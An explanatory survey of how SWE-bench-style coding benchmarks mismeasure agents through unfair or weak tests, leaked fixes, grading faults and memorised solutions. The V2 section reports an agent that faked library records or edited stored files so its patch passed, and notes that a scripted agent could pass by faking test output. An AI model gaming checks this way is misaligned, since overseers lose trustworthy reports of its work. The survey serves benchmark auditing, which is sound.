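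Sometimes the instruction and the tests contradict each other. In a SWE-bench Pro task about tables of contents, the instruction describes the output down to the spacing and shows one space at the start of a line, but the hidden tests require two, so an agent that copies the example exactly will fail.

### OpenAI's audits

*Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that in 2024, OpenAI's annotators flagged 61.1% of the SWE-bench tasks they sampled for having tests that might reject valid solutions. The screening was meant to remove those tasks before OpenAI selected the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of how well it had worked.

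The audit covered 138 Verified tasks that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked the problems they raised. These are the results, with task counts worked out from OpenAI's percentages:

| Finding | Tasks | Share of the 138 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow tests | 49 | 35.5% |
| Wide tests | 26 | 18.8% |
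| Other serious flaws | 7 | 5.1% |
| All flawed tasks | 82 | 59.4% |

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that o3 did not solve reliably, which are more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. The 82 tasks with faulty tests make up 16.4% of all 500. The real share could be higher, because the audit did not cover the 362 tasks that o3 solved reliably. The audit also could not reveal many false passes, because a task counted as solved, and was left out of the sample, if wrong patches passed in all 64 runs.

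OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026 after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents ran the tests and explored each repository, and a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five experienced engineers judged each task.

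| Stage | Tasks | Share of the 731 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the filter | 286 | 39.1% |
| Broken, according to the agents and researcher | 200 | 27.4% |
| Broken, according to the engineers | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The reviews did not include the 445 tasks that passed the filter, so they could not catch any problems the filter had missed. The engineers and the agents differed most over tests that check too little, which the engineers found in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

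Models can solve some broken tasks. OpenAI also reports that the best models had reached 80.3% on the same 731 tasks. Even by the lower count of 200 broken tasks, at least 7.7% of the benchmark must have been both broken and solved. Some of those tasks have tests that are too easy to pass, and in others the models must have produced the detail that the tests required.

Dan and colleagues reviewed the same 731 tasks and sorted the faulty ones by their main defect. The largest group, with 247 tasks, had faults in the grading program or the environment. In another 141, the tests required something the instruction never stated, and in 15 the instruction contradicted the tests. A further 34 had insufficient tests, and in 22 the instruction gave away part of the solution. Strict tests were therefore much more common than lenient ones, though reviewers are also more likely to notice strict tests,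 since a failed run gives them a reason to look.

### Measuring the gap between the issue and the tests

When a patch fails a test, that is weak evidence that the test is unfair, because the patch may be wrong. OpenAI needed teams of engineers to tell unfair tests from wrong patches. In November 2026, Aggarwal and Hu showed that language models can do much of this checking.

Aggarwal and Hu gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the issue text and the hidden tests, but not the developers' fix. They told each model to imagine competent developers who had read only the issue, and to rate whether all their correct fixes would pass, from 1 (the tests check what the issue describes) to 4 (the tests check how the fix was written). They called a task overspecified only if both models rated it 3 or higher.

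They first tried the method on 206 tasks with known answers. The models flagged 100 of the 112 tasks that human reviewers had found too strict (89%), and 4 of the 94 that seemed fine (4%). These were clear cases, so the method probably does worse on borderline ones.

It flagged 117 of the 500 Verified tasks (23%) and 258 of the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks (35%). On average, the 30 best public submissions to Verified resolved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

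That difference alone doesn't show that the tests are unfair, because flagged tasks might just be harder. So Aggarwal and Hu regraded patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests, this time with looser tests. Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote each flagged test to remove any requirements the issue didn't specify. The new tests still had to fail on the old code, pass with the reference patch and accept the agents' patches that had passed before. For comparison, the model also loosened tests that neither judge had flagged.

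| | Flagged by both models | Flagged by neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks with suitable failed patches | 108 | 79 |
| Failed patches | 2,186 | 417 |
| Patches that passed the looser tests | 1,331 (61%) | 120 (29%) |

The comparison group matters because any weaker test lets more patches through. In that group, 96 of the 120 newly passing patches came from five tasks. Aggarwal and Hu read some of these patches and found that, for four of the five tasks, the patches fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one. Some of the 1,331 patches are probably wrong in the same way. One loosened Pylint test accepts any absolute path containing "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which would be wrong.

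Another weakness is that Claude Opus 5.5 was both a judge and the editor of the tests, so the experiment partly repeats one model's opinion. Still, flagged tasks released patches at about twice the rate of the others, with a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 50 percentage points for the difference. At least some of the rejected patches were very likely good.

Tests written for a benchmark can have the same problem. *TestJack* (2026) counts 29 of DeepSWE's 113 purpose-written tasks (25.7%) as underspecified, although the builders had reviewed them. It is difficult to state everything a solution must do to pass a test, even for someone who is trying to.

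### When a wrong fix passes

SymPy, an algebra library, has a class `Point2D` for points in a plane, which doesn't allow imaginary coordinates. A user reported that creating a point with the coordinates 1 and 2 failed with the message "Imaginary coordinates are not permitted" when automatic evaluation was off. With evaluation off, SymPy leaves the imaginary part of each number as an unevaluated expression, and the check rejected any number whose imaginary part was such an expression.

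The developers corrected the check so that it tests whether the imaginary part is zero. CodeStory, a repair agent, instead made SymPy skip the check whenever evaluation is off. The user's example then works and the hidden tests pass, but SymPy also accepts a point whose first coordinate is imaginary, which it should refuse.

Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) open *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* with this patch. They studied, in three stages, all the plausible patches that the agents CodeStory, LearnByInteract and OpenHands had produced for Verified.

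When researchers ran all the existing test files in each repository, not only those that the developers had changed, 7.8% of the plausible patches failed, and the agents' resolution rates fell by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

Next, they built PatchDiff, a tool that looks for differences between an agent's patch and the reference patch. It finds functions that the two patches affect and asks a language model to write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. PatchDiff found a difference for 29.6% of the plausible patches.

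A difference is not necessarily a mistake, because an issue often allows more than one behaviour. So the researchers read a sample of 77 patches for which PatchDiff had found a difference. They judged 22 (28.6%) to be certainly incorrect and could not be certain of an error in the other 55. From this they estimate that about 11% of all plausible patches were wrong, and that these had inflated the three agents' resolution rates by about 6 points.

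In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write additional tests and found 36 SWE-bench tasks whose original tests were insufficient. The new tests rejected 170 of the 599 patches that had passed the original tests on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, and 92 of 584 on Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) uses a more aggressive method, in which a model first writes wrong patches that pass the existing tests and then writes tests to reject them. *SWE-Proof* (2026) reports a search for any input on which a passing patch behaves differently from the reference patch.

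| Source | Patches examined | How the passing patches were checked again | Share rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | Three agents on Verified | All of the developers' tests | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | The same | The above, PatchDiff and reading a sample | About 11% |
| *UTBoost* | Various agents on Verified | Extra tests written by a model | 15.7% |
| *SWE-ABS* | The 30 best submissions to Verified | Tests designed to defeat wrong patches | About 20% |
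| *SWE-Proof* | Patches for Verified | Search for departures from the reference patch | 26.8% |

The agents differ from row to row, but much of the spread probably comes from different standards of correctness. The higher figures come from methods that search harder for faults. The figure in the last row is based on the reference patch as the definition of a correct fix, so it may count as wrong some patches that solve the user's problem in a different but legitimate way. A test that a model writes by consulting the reference patch can be too strict for the same reason that a developer's test can. About 11% is the most cautious estimate because it counts only patches that people judged definitely wrong.

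In a review of 100 patches that *SWE-ABS* had rejected, 46 had faulty logic and 29 fixed the main case but left related code unchanged. The rest mostly mixed up data types or failed on boundary values, such as empty input.

Tests can also leave most of a change unchecked. One SWE-bench Pro task is to add a cache (a store of results for reuse) to Flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off. The hidden tests cover only error handling, so, as Dan and colleagues point out, an agent could pass with a cache that never stores or finds anything.

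### When the report contains the answer

People who report bugs are often programmers, and some of them include the fix in the report. Aleithan measured how often this happens, first in a 2024 paper with colleagues and then in a master's thesis, Aleithan (2025), *SWE-Bench+*. For the thesis, Aleithan manually compared the developers' fixes with 251 passing patches written by SWE-agent using GPT-4.

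For 84 of the patches (33.47%), the issue report or its comments stated the solution or strongly hinted at it. Another 62 patches (24.70%) were wrong, incomplete or in an unrelated part of the code, but passed because the tests were weak. That leaves 105 patches, so Aleithan concludes that the agent's resolution rate on the 2,294 tasks should fall from 12.47% to 4.58%.

The fall is smaller than it looks. The 251 reviewed patches are only 10.9% of the tasks, so the starting figure includes about 35 successes that were not reviewed. The 84 cases also include solutions that appeared only in the comments, which an agent does not see if it is given only the issue's title and body. A patch based on a leaked solution can still be correct. Its success shows that the agent can apply a suggested fix, which developers need, but not that it can diagnose a fault.

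If a task's instruction leaves out a name that the tests need, good patches fail, but if it includes too much, it gives the fix away. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) notes that benchmark builders often deal with unclear tasks by adding names or requirements taken from the reference patch. In a SWE-bench Pro task from the email program Tutanota, the instruction specified which block of error-handling code to change.

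### Why the errors matter most near the top

False failures and false passes partly cancel in an average. A simple formula shows how they affect agents of different strength. Let *c* be the share of tasks that an agent fixes correctly, *r* the share of correct fixes that the tests reject, and *w* the share of wrong fixes that they accept:

score = *c* × (1 − *r*) + (1 − *c*) × *w*

Suppose the tests reject 5% of correct fixes and accept 15% of wrong ones. An agent that correctly fixes 20% of the tasks scores 31%, and more than a third of the fixes that pass are wrong. An agent that correctly fixes 96% scores 91.8%, and more than half of its failures are correct fixes that the tests rejected.

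The tests will also reject a smaller share of correct fixes from an agent that tends to pick the same names and messages as the developers. Suppose one agent really fixes 96% of the tasks and the tests reject 2% of its correct fixes. It scores 94.7%. A better agent that fixes 98% but has 5% of its correct fixes rejected scores 93.4%, so it ranks lower.

These percentages are invented, but Aggarwal and Hu's results suggest that such reversals could be common. They flagged 5% of the tasks that at least nine in ten of the top submissions resolved, and 85% of those that none resolved. The tasks that could separate strong agents therefore often have doubtful tests. When they counted every patch that passed the loosened tests as a success, each of the 30 submissions gained between 33 and 60 tasks, and 28 of them changed rank, by up to ten places. The real gains are probably smaller, since some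 of those patches are wrong. Aggarwal and Hu report that the stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* also changed the rank of all 30 submissions.

The newest models score well above those 30 earlier submissions, and much of their advantage must come from the flagged tasks. On Vals AI's figures, Claude Opus 5 resolved 97.0% of Verified's 500 tasks, so it failed 15 and passed at least 102 of the 117 flagged ones. The earlier submissions passed about 373 of the 500 tasks on average, including about 36 of the flagged ones. Claude Opus 5 therefore solved about 112 more tasks than their average, and flagged tasks account for at least 66 of that difference.

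Aggarwal and Hu give three ways an agent can pass such a task: it may guess the missing detail, infer it from the repository, or remember it from training. All three earn the same score. Inferring the detail is a real skill, because a good contributor also studies how a project usually words its warnings, but a lucky guess or a remembered answer would not help with a new bug in another project.

Large gaps are safer to interpret than small ones. Claude Opus 5 is 28 points ahead of GPT-5 on Vals AI's figures, and all the flagged tasks together account for only 23 points, so strict tests cannot explain the whole gap, though they could easily explain a gap of two or three points. Dan and colleagues warn against reading small differences among the strongest systems as differences in capability, even on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on that version and Claude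 Fable 5.1 scored 99.1%, a difference of two tasks out of 642.

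## What does screening or repairing the tasks by hand change?

Benchmark maintainers can drop a faulty task or correct its description or grading files. OpenAI dropped faulty tasks when it made SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI developers, had people rewrite the descriptions for SWE-Bench Pro in 2025. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues used both methods for SWE-Bench Pro V2. All three efforts made the grading fairer but moved the tasks further from what users write.

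### How 1,699 tasks became 500

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with experience in Python. Each had to pass a trial based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's own engineers had labelled. The developers then reviewed 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, with three of them judging each task separately. They answered four questions:

- Does the issue say clearly enough what a solution must do?
- Would the fail-to-pass tests reject valid solutions?
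- How long would a developer need for the fix?
- Does the task have any other serious problem, such as tests that are easy to trick?

Annotators answered the first two questions on a scale from 0 to 3, where 2 or 3 meant that the task was unsuitable. OpenAI took the most severe of the three ratings, so a single objection was enough to remove a task.

The developers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for a vague issue and 61.1% for unfair tests, and the screening removed 68.3% in all. At least 31% of the tasks therefore had both problems, so most vague issues also came with unfair tests. For example, in a scikit-learn task, a user noticed that a function ignored its `copy` setting and asked, "Is there anything I am missing?" The hidden test requires a warning with exact wording, including the version in which the setting will disappear. The project's developers had settled on that wording while discussing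 the pull request, which the agent cannot see.

About 540 tasks survived. After including the long ones, OpenAI filled the remaining places at random until it had 500.

Dropping a task whenever one developer objects also removes sound tasks. If each developer independently objected to one sound task in ten, three developers would remove 27% of the sound tasks. OpenAI said the screening was probably overzealous, but its 2026 audit still found serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks. Reviewers who read an issue and its tests may not think of every reasonable fix that the tests would reject.

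The screening doubled the score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model. With the best scaffold, GPT-4o resolved 16% of the original tasks and 33.2% of the Verified ones. Part of the rise came from the larger share of short tasks, but OpenAI found that scores also rose within groups of similar difficulty. Based on these two scores, GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of the removed tasks, so many of them were unfair or unclear, but not all were impossible.

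The developers judged the text and the tests. OpenAI and SWE-bench's makers dealt with the environments separately by moving the grading into containers, but some problems remained. According to Epoch AI, some tests need network access, and some old code does not work with the library versions specified for it. OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on only 477 of the 500 tasks, and Anthropic reported Claude Sonnet 3.7's on 489. Anthropic then fixed the remaining tasks and used all 500 for later releases.

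### How SWE-Bench Pro rewrote the reports

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,865 tasks from 41 repositories, with one public part and two private ones.

| Part | Tasks | Repositories | Access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public | 731 | 11 open-source projects | Tasks and scores are public |
| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Private, for checking later whether models have been tuned to the public part |
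| Commercial | 276 | 18 private ones bought from startups | Code is private, scores are public |

The open-source projects all use copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code on the same terms. The researchers hoped this would discourage companies from training models on the code. They also left out very small fixes, and the remaining reference patches change an average of 107.4 lines in 4.1 files.

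SWE-bench starts from a pull request that names an issue, whereas Deng and colleagues started from pairs of consecutive commits, so they could make a task even if nobody had written a usable report. One commit message was only "enable vCard v4.0 contact import (close #1328)", where a vCard is a file that holds an address-book contact. A human writer used this line and the code to write a full report with a title, the effects on users, steps to reproduce the failure, and a list of the contact fields that the program must import.

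Writers then added up to two more parts to each description. These were a list of requirements, covering behaviour that the hidden tests check, and an interface, naming any functions or classes that the tests call. In a task from Open Library, the Internet Archive's catalogue of books, the agent has to make the program look up missing details in Google Books. One requirement is that the program logs a warning and skips the book if Google returns more than one result. The interface names the function `fetch_google_book`, the file it belongs in, its input and its output.

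Scale Labs presents this as an alternative to discarding under-specified issues, because it keeps the original programming problem while making it solvable. The requirements are meant to describe behaviour without giving away the solution. But a list of files and functions helps an agent find the right place in a large codebase, which is one of the difficulties of repair.

Deng and colleagues tested how much the additions matter by removing them:

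| Model | Full description | Problem statement only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 25.9% | 8.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 8.2% |

The researchers attribute the drop to false failures, because agents without the additions choose different names and designs, which the tests reject. That is plausible, but they did not check how many of the rejected patches were correct, and some agents may have built the wrong thing. The results are also hard to reconcile with the researchers' aim that an agent should be able to solve each task from the problem statement alone.

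### How the V2 team repaired the tasks

A team from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI revised the 731 public tasks to make V2. One of V2's two lead researchers also co-led the original benchmark. After two earlier rounds of corrections, Dan and colleagues ran two audits with AI agents. In one, an agent compared each instruction with the tests and the reference patch without running anything, and flagged 161 tasks. In the other, four combinations of model and scaffold attempted every task, and a model read the failed runs to judge whether the agent or the task was at fault. This audit flagged 54 tasks, 39 of them new, for a total of 200.

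Twenty-three contracted engineers, each working in a programming language they use professionally, then checked every flag. This took 404 hours, or about two hours per flagged task. They recorded whether each claim was true and cited the line that proved it. They rejected the flag on 45 tasks, most often because an agent had wrongly claimed that the instruction gave away the solution.

The engineers' rule for repairs was that the instruction must state any behaviour that the reference patch adds and a hidden test checks, but not how the developers implemented it. They did not alter a test to match an instruction. If the tests were at fault, they usually discarded the task.

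A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, checked each edited instruction by writing a solution from the edited text alone. The team released the edit only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A pass is strong evidence that the instruction contains enough information, but the check cannot reveal an instruction that contains too much, because extra hints make it easier to pass. One successful solution also doesn't prove that every other correct solution would pass.

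In a final review of the whole set, the team edited 340 more tasks. It changed the instruction in 116 of them, the grading files in 223 and a test in one.

| | Repaired | No task-specific change | Discarded | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged by the two agent audits | 68 | 43 | 89 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 323 | 208 | 0 | 531 |
| All | 391 | 251 | 89 | 731 |

The 391 repaired and 251 otherwise unchanged tasks make up the 642 in V2. Whether a task survived depended on the kind of fault:

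| Main fault | Repaired | Discarded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grading program or environment | 228 | 19 |
| Tests require something the instruction omits | 119 | 22 |
| Instruction gives away part of the solution | 18 | 4 |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The engineers did not write new tests, so they discarded nearly every task whose tests checked too little. Like SWE-bench's first filters, V2 therefore favours changes that the original developers had tested well.

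### A correct patch that the grader could not read

A task from Flipt, a feature-switching tool, shows the effect of repairing the grading program. The agent has to change Flipt's settings for tracing, which records a request's path through a system. An old setting turned on one tracing program, Jaeger. The new version has a general switch for tracing and a field for the program's name.

Flipt's tests read a fixture, a sample settings file called `advanced.yml` that uses all the options. A correct patch also updates this fixture, and Claude Opus 5's did. The hidden test patch included the developers' own update to the same file. A patch file lists the old lines that must be present, so it cannot be applied if someone has already changed them. The original grading program reset the test code before it applied the test patch, but left the fixture as the agent had edited it, so the test patch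 failed to apply and Claude Opus 5's correct fix counted as a failure.

The new grading program restores every file that the test patch touches before it applies the patch and runs the tests, and the same fix passes. Dan and colleagues count 44 runs by Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, that failed in this way under the old program, and none that did under the new one.

Other repairs were also unrelated to the programming problem. For projects in Go, the old program ran all the tests in the repository, and some runs ran out of time or memory. Dan and colleagues limited the run to the relevant tests on 253 tasks. On 47 others, the program that read the test log assigned some tests to the wrong file and missed failures.

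V2 also grades each patch in a fresh container. The old grading program ran the tests in the container the agent had just used, so a scripted agent could pass without fixing anything by replacing Python with a program that printed "PASSED". Real agents sometimes exploited the same weakness. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could not download a library it needed, it faked the library's records or edited the stored copy, so its patch passed in its own container but failed in the fresh one.

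### Why 66% and 30% can both be right

Dan and colleagues repaired or discarded 480 of the 731 tasks, or 66%, whereas OpenAI had estimated that about 30% were broken. Most of the difference arises because V2 counts a task as repaired if the team changed any of its files, including the script that runs its tests. For 223 tasks, the team changed only grading files. Many of these tasks probably gave correct results in most runs, because narrowing the set of tests a script runs can prevent a crash on one machine and make no difference on another.

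Without the faults in the grading program or environment and the "other" group, 212 tasks remain, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's estimate, though partly by coincidence. The 212 include 22 tasks whose instructions gave away part of the solution, which was not one of OpenAI's four main categories. OpenAI also counted a missing requirement as a fault only if an agent could not reasonably infer it from the surrounding code, while V2's engineers often added a name or an exact value as a precaution. Nobody has published a comparison of the two lists, so it is unclear how many tasks appear on both.

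### A second repair of the same tasks

Zheng, Shang and colleagues published another repair, SWE-Bench Pro Verified, in September 2026. Dan and colleagues, a rival team, describe it in their own paper, so their account may not be neutral. According to them, Zheng's team corrected 102 tasks that public complaints and outside audits, including OpenAI's, had identified. Zheng's team also hid test files from the agents and blocked websites that host code, which stopped agents from downloading published fixes.

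| | SWE-Bench Pro Verified | SWE-Bench Pro V2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tasks examined | Those that others had reported | All 731 |
| Check on a repaired task | Trial runs by models | An engineer's blind re-implementation |
| Network access while the agent works | Blocks a list of websites | Allows only the connection to the model |

The human check costs more than a check by models, but success is stronger evidence that the repair worked. A model that remembers a project's code from training may pass even though the instruction still omits a detail, and the V2 engineers were less likely to know the code. However, a team can run models many times, which would expose an instruction that only some readers understand.

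*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) shows how hard such repairs are to automate. It audited 2,265 tasks from SWE-Gym, the collection for training agents. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and their coding agents looked for correct fixes that the tests rejected, and each suspected case had to be confirmed by running the tests on an actual fix. The audit found this fault in 1,091 tasks (48%), although the two models disagreed about 128 of them.

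To repair a task, the system added a list of requirements to its description. It accepted the repaired task only if two models found that the list did not reveal the solution, and if the task then passed the audit. Of 588 attempts, 184 (31%) succeeded.

SWE-Bench Pro scores now refer to several different versions of the benchmark. *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, uses all 731 original tasks but hides the project's history and blocks GitHub. In its tests, GPT-5.4 resolved 50.5% of tasks in a simple command-line scaffold and 54.7% in OpenAI's Codex, while OpenAI had reported 57.7%. Scores on V2 are not directly comparable with any of these because the tasks differ.

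### How high the scores rose

Claude Opus 5 now fails only four of V2's 642 tasks. The table shows some of the 11 systems that Dan and colleagues tested.

| Model | Scaffold | Tasks resolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 99.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Code | 99.1% |
| Kimi K3 | mini-swe-agent | 97.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 96.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | mini-swe-agent | 94.9% |
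| Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Code | 93.2% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | mini-swe-agent | 87.2% |

The best score OpenAI had cited for the original 731 tasks, in July 2026, was 80.3%. Discarding tasks that agents had failed raises a score by itself. A system with 80.3% solved 587 tasks, and if it had failed all 89 discarded tasks, it would score 91.4% on the remaining 642. So the discards can explain at most 11 of the 19 points between 80.3% and 99.4%. They probably explain less, because 33 of the discarded tasks had tests that were too easy to pass. The rest must come from the repairs, newer models and better scaffolds, but the published scores don't separate these causes.

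At least one system solved each of the 642 tasks, so none of them is impossible. A solvable task can still be unfair if its tests accept one correct design and reject another. Dan and colleagues used Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to find faulty tasks, so they were more likely to notice a test that wrongly rejected a solution from one of these models than one that wrongly rejected a solution from Gemini. This could have helped Claude Opus 5 a little. It can't have helped much overall, since GPT-5.6 Sol, with 95.5%, scored below Kimi K3, which had no part in the audits.

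### What the clear instructions leave out

All these efforts favour clear descriptions because grading by hidden tests works only if the agent knows what the tests expect. But few users would write descriptions like these. For example, the repaired vuls instruction now mentions removing the `.app` ending, which a person who wants a list of Mac applications is unlikely to think of. Part of a developer's job is to notice this case and choose a sensible answer, and V2 no longer tests that. Deng and colleagues acknowledged the same limit in 2025, writing that their scores measure how well a model carries out a detailed request rather than how it resolves ambiguity.

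Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, measured how far the benchmarks are from real requests. They took the first message from coding sessions in the SWE-chat collection and kept 718 that a person had written and that asked for a bug fix or a new feature. GPT-5.4 then sorted the contents of these messages and of the tasks in Verified and SWE-Bench Pro. In 88% of the real requests, the user gave only the problem, sometimes with a stray detail such as a link. Only 7% of the benchmark tasks were as sparse. For bug fixes, the differences were largest in these details:

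| Information given | Real requests | Benchmark tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the program should do instead | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce the bug | 8.9% | 66.9% |
| The user's system and versions | 3.3% | 25.9% |

Kim and colleagues rewrote 381 benchmark tasks in the style of real users, leaving out the details that users usually omit, but kept the code and hidden tests the same. One Sphinx task became "Fix the glossary duplicate-term error caused by different casing", followed by the warning message. They ran seven models three times on each version, and every model did worse on the shorter one. Scores fell by 6.4 percentage points on average, by 9.1 for bug fixes and 3.7 for new features. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, so the wording of tasks can also change how models rank.

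In further runs with four of the models, removing the sentence that said what the program should do lowered the share of bug fixes they resolved by 8 points. Removing the reproduction steps, system details and other remarks lowered it by only 1.8 points altogether, and a casual tone made no consistent difference.

These drops reflect how the reports were shortened as well as how badly agents cope with short reports. For the SWE-Bench Pro tasks, Kim and colleagues had merged the written requirements into the description, so removing the desired behaviour also removed details that the tests check. Some failed patches may have been reasonable answers to the shorter request. But agents still received SWE-Bench Pro's list of function names, which real users don't supply and which may explain the smaller drop for new features. Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models of 2026, which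 may be better at inferring what a user wants.

Their real requests also come from conversations with coding agents, where a user can answer a question or correct a mistake. People who post in an issue tracker write to strangers and often give more detail. OpenAI's screening is more direct evidence about issue trackers, because its developers flagged more than a third of the reports as too vague, even though every report had already led to a merged fix.

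Some newer benchmarks are designed to grade how agents handle missing information. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) has 163 tasks, selected from more than 2,000 candidates. It lists the requirements that matter for each solution but are missing from the issue, an average of 4.53 per task, so an agent's understanding of the request can be scored separately from its code.

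Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades patches against criteria that include code design as well as correctness. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8% on this benchmark, compared with 96.9% on V2, and the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. Cognition argues that models still struggle to infer what users want and to respect unwritten constraints. The result calls for some caution because Cognition sells the coding agent Devin. FrontierCode's larger tasks and stricter grading may also contribute to the gap between the two benchmarks, and Cognition did not test how much of it comes from unstated requirements.

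## Do public, ageing issues inflate scores?

A GitHub-issue benchmark needs problems whose fixes and tests are public, and companies train language models on public code. A model's training data may therefore include benchmark tasks or their fixes, which researchers call contamination. SWE-bench is particularly exposed because its projects are popular and many of its issues are years old.

A model can learn a fix without training on the benchmark. Once the developers had merged the fix for astropy-14365, new copies of Astropy contained the pattern with `re.IGNORECASE`, so a company could remove every copy of SWE-bench from its training data and still train on that line. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) looked for such fixes in The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training models, with data up to September 2023. It contains all 12 SWE-bench Verified projects and the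 fixes for 78.9% of the 500 tasks.

Seeing a project's code in training doesn't by itself make a model's score misleading. A model can't repeat most of the code it has read, and some of what it learns is useful. An agent that knows Django well will also fix new Django bugs faster, which is what a Django user wants. Remembering the fix for a benchmark issue raises the score but doesn't help the agent fix new bugs. Most studies of contamination have trouble separating these two kinds of knowledge.

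### Can models recite the fixes?

OpenAI first noticed the problem when GPT-5.2 solved 31 Verified tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly specify. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

In February 2026, OpenAI published a test in which GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every Verified task. GPT-5 could see the description, the reference patch and the tests, and had 15 turns per task to draw out details. After each turn, another model rated how much the answer revealed beyond what was in the question. For some tasks, all three models reproduced the reference patch or exact wording from the description. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash wrote out Django's corrected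 pattern for valid usernames.

The recall was sometimes less exact than it looks. In a task about logging in without a username, GPT-5.2 produced the developers' new condition, `if username is None or password is None`, from the task's identifier and a fragment of the issue. OpenAI calls this the exact reference patch, but GPT-5.2 put the condition before the step where Django looks for the username under a custom field name, while the developers put it after. GPT-5.2's version would reject logins from programs that pass an email address under its own field name.

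OpenAI gives no count of the tasks its models could recite. It found fewer and weaker cases on SWE-bench Pro than on Verified, and no model produced a complete reference patch on Pro. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts cases on Verified. Human experts showed each issue to a model piece by piece, without any code, and noted correct details that the model added. Every model tested showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and supplied lines of the patch or details of the tests on more than 18%. The 65% includes answers that only named the right file or function, which a model could infer from general knowledge of the project. The 18% is better evidence of remembered fixes, though a model can also guess a very short patch.

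A model that can recite a fix under questioning may still work the problem out when it solves the task. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Verification*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 nine Verified tasks, each in five separate sessions. OpenAI had used three of them as examples of contamination. On two of these, both from Django, the model wrote the same patch in all five sessions, in about five seconds and without any analysis, and the patches closely matched the developers'. On the third, from Astropy, it analysed the problem and wrote a different patch each time, so Song considers it genuinely solved.

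Nine tasks are too few to estimate how common either behaviour is. Repetition is also an uncertain sign of memorisation, since a model may write the same obvious one-line fix every time. On another Astropy task, the model wrote nearly identical patches in all five sessions, and they did not resemble the reference patch.

### Can models name the faulty file without seeing the code?

Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave models only the project's name and the issue text and asked which file needed changing. An agent would normally have to search the code to find it. The models named a correct file for up to 76% of the Verified tasks, but for at most 53% of 245 similar tasks from seven other popular projects, including NumPy and pandas.

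In another test, the researchers deleted the functions that the developers had changed and asked models to write them again from the issue and the rest of the file. They then measured the share of five-token runs (tokens are words or parts of words) that matched the developers' code. This share reached 35% on SWE-bench tasks and 18% on other benchmarks.

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) point out that memory is only one possible explanation for the gap in naming the faulty file. OpenAI's annotators chose the Verified issues for their clarity, and a clear report makes the faulty file easier to guess. The two groups also differ in their projects and in the size of their fixes.

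To control for some of these differences, Yang and colleagues paired 199 Verified tasks with other bug fixes from the same projects. The two fixes in a pair had to be merged within a year of each other, have issues of similar length and change almost the same number of files. The researchers dropped 98 pairs because at least one issue named a file that its fix changed, and one more because both fixes addressed the same problem. For each issue in the remaining 100 pairs, a model could name up to three files.

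| Model | Verified tasks | Paired fixes | Difference in points | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 71% | 61% | +10 | −3 to +23 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64% | 57% | +7 | −7 to +21 |

Both models did better on the benchmark tasks, but the intervals for the difference include zero, so it could be chance. The intervals also include gaps of more than 20 points, and Yang and colleagues stress that their result doesn't rule out an effect of memory.

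The comparison is also limited because the paired fixes were public before GPT-4.1's training data ended, so the model may have seen them too. The audit can only detect whether the model remembers the benchmark's tasks better than the paired fixes. If it remembered both equally well, the audit would find no difference, even if memory raised its accuracy on both.

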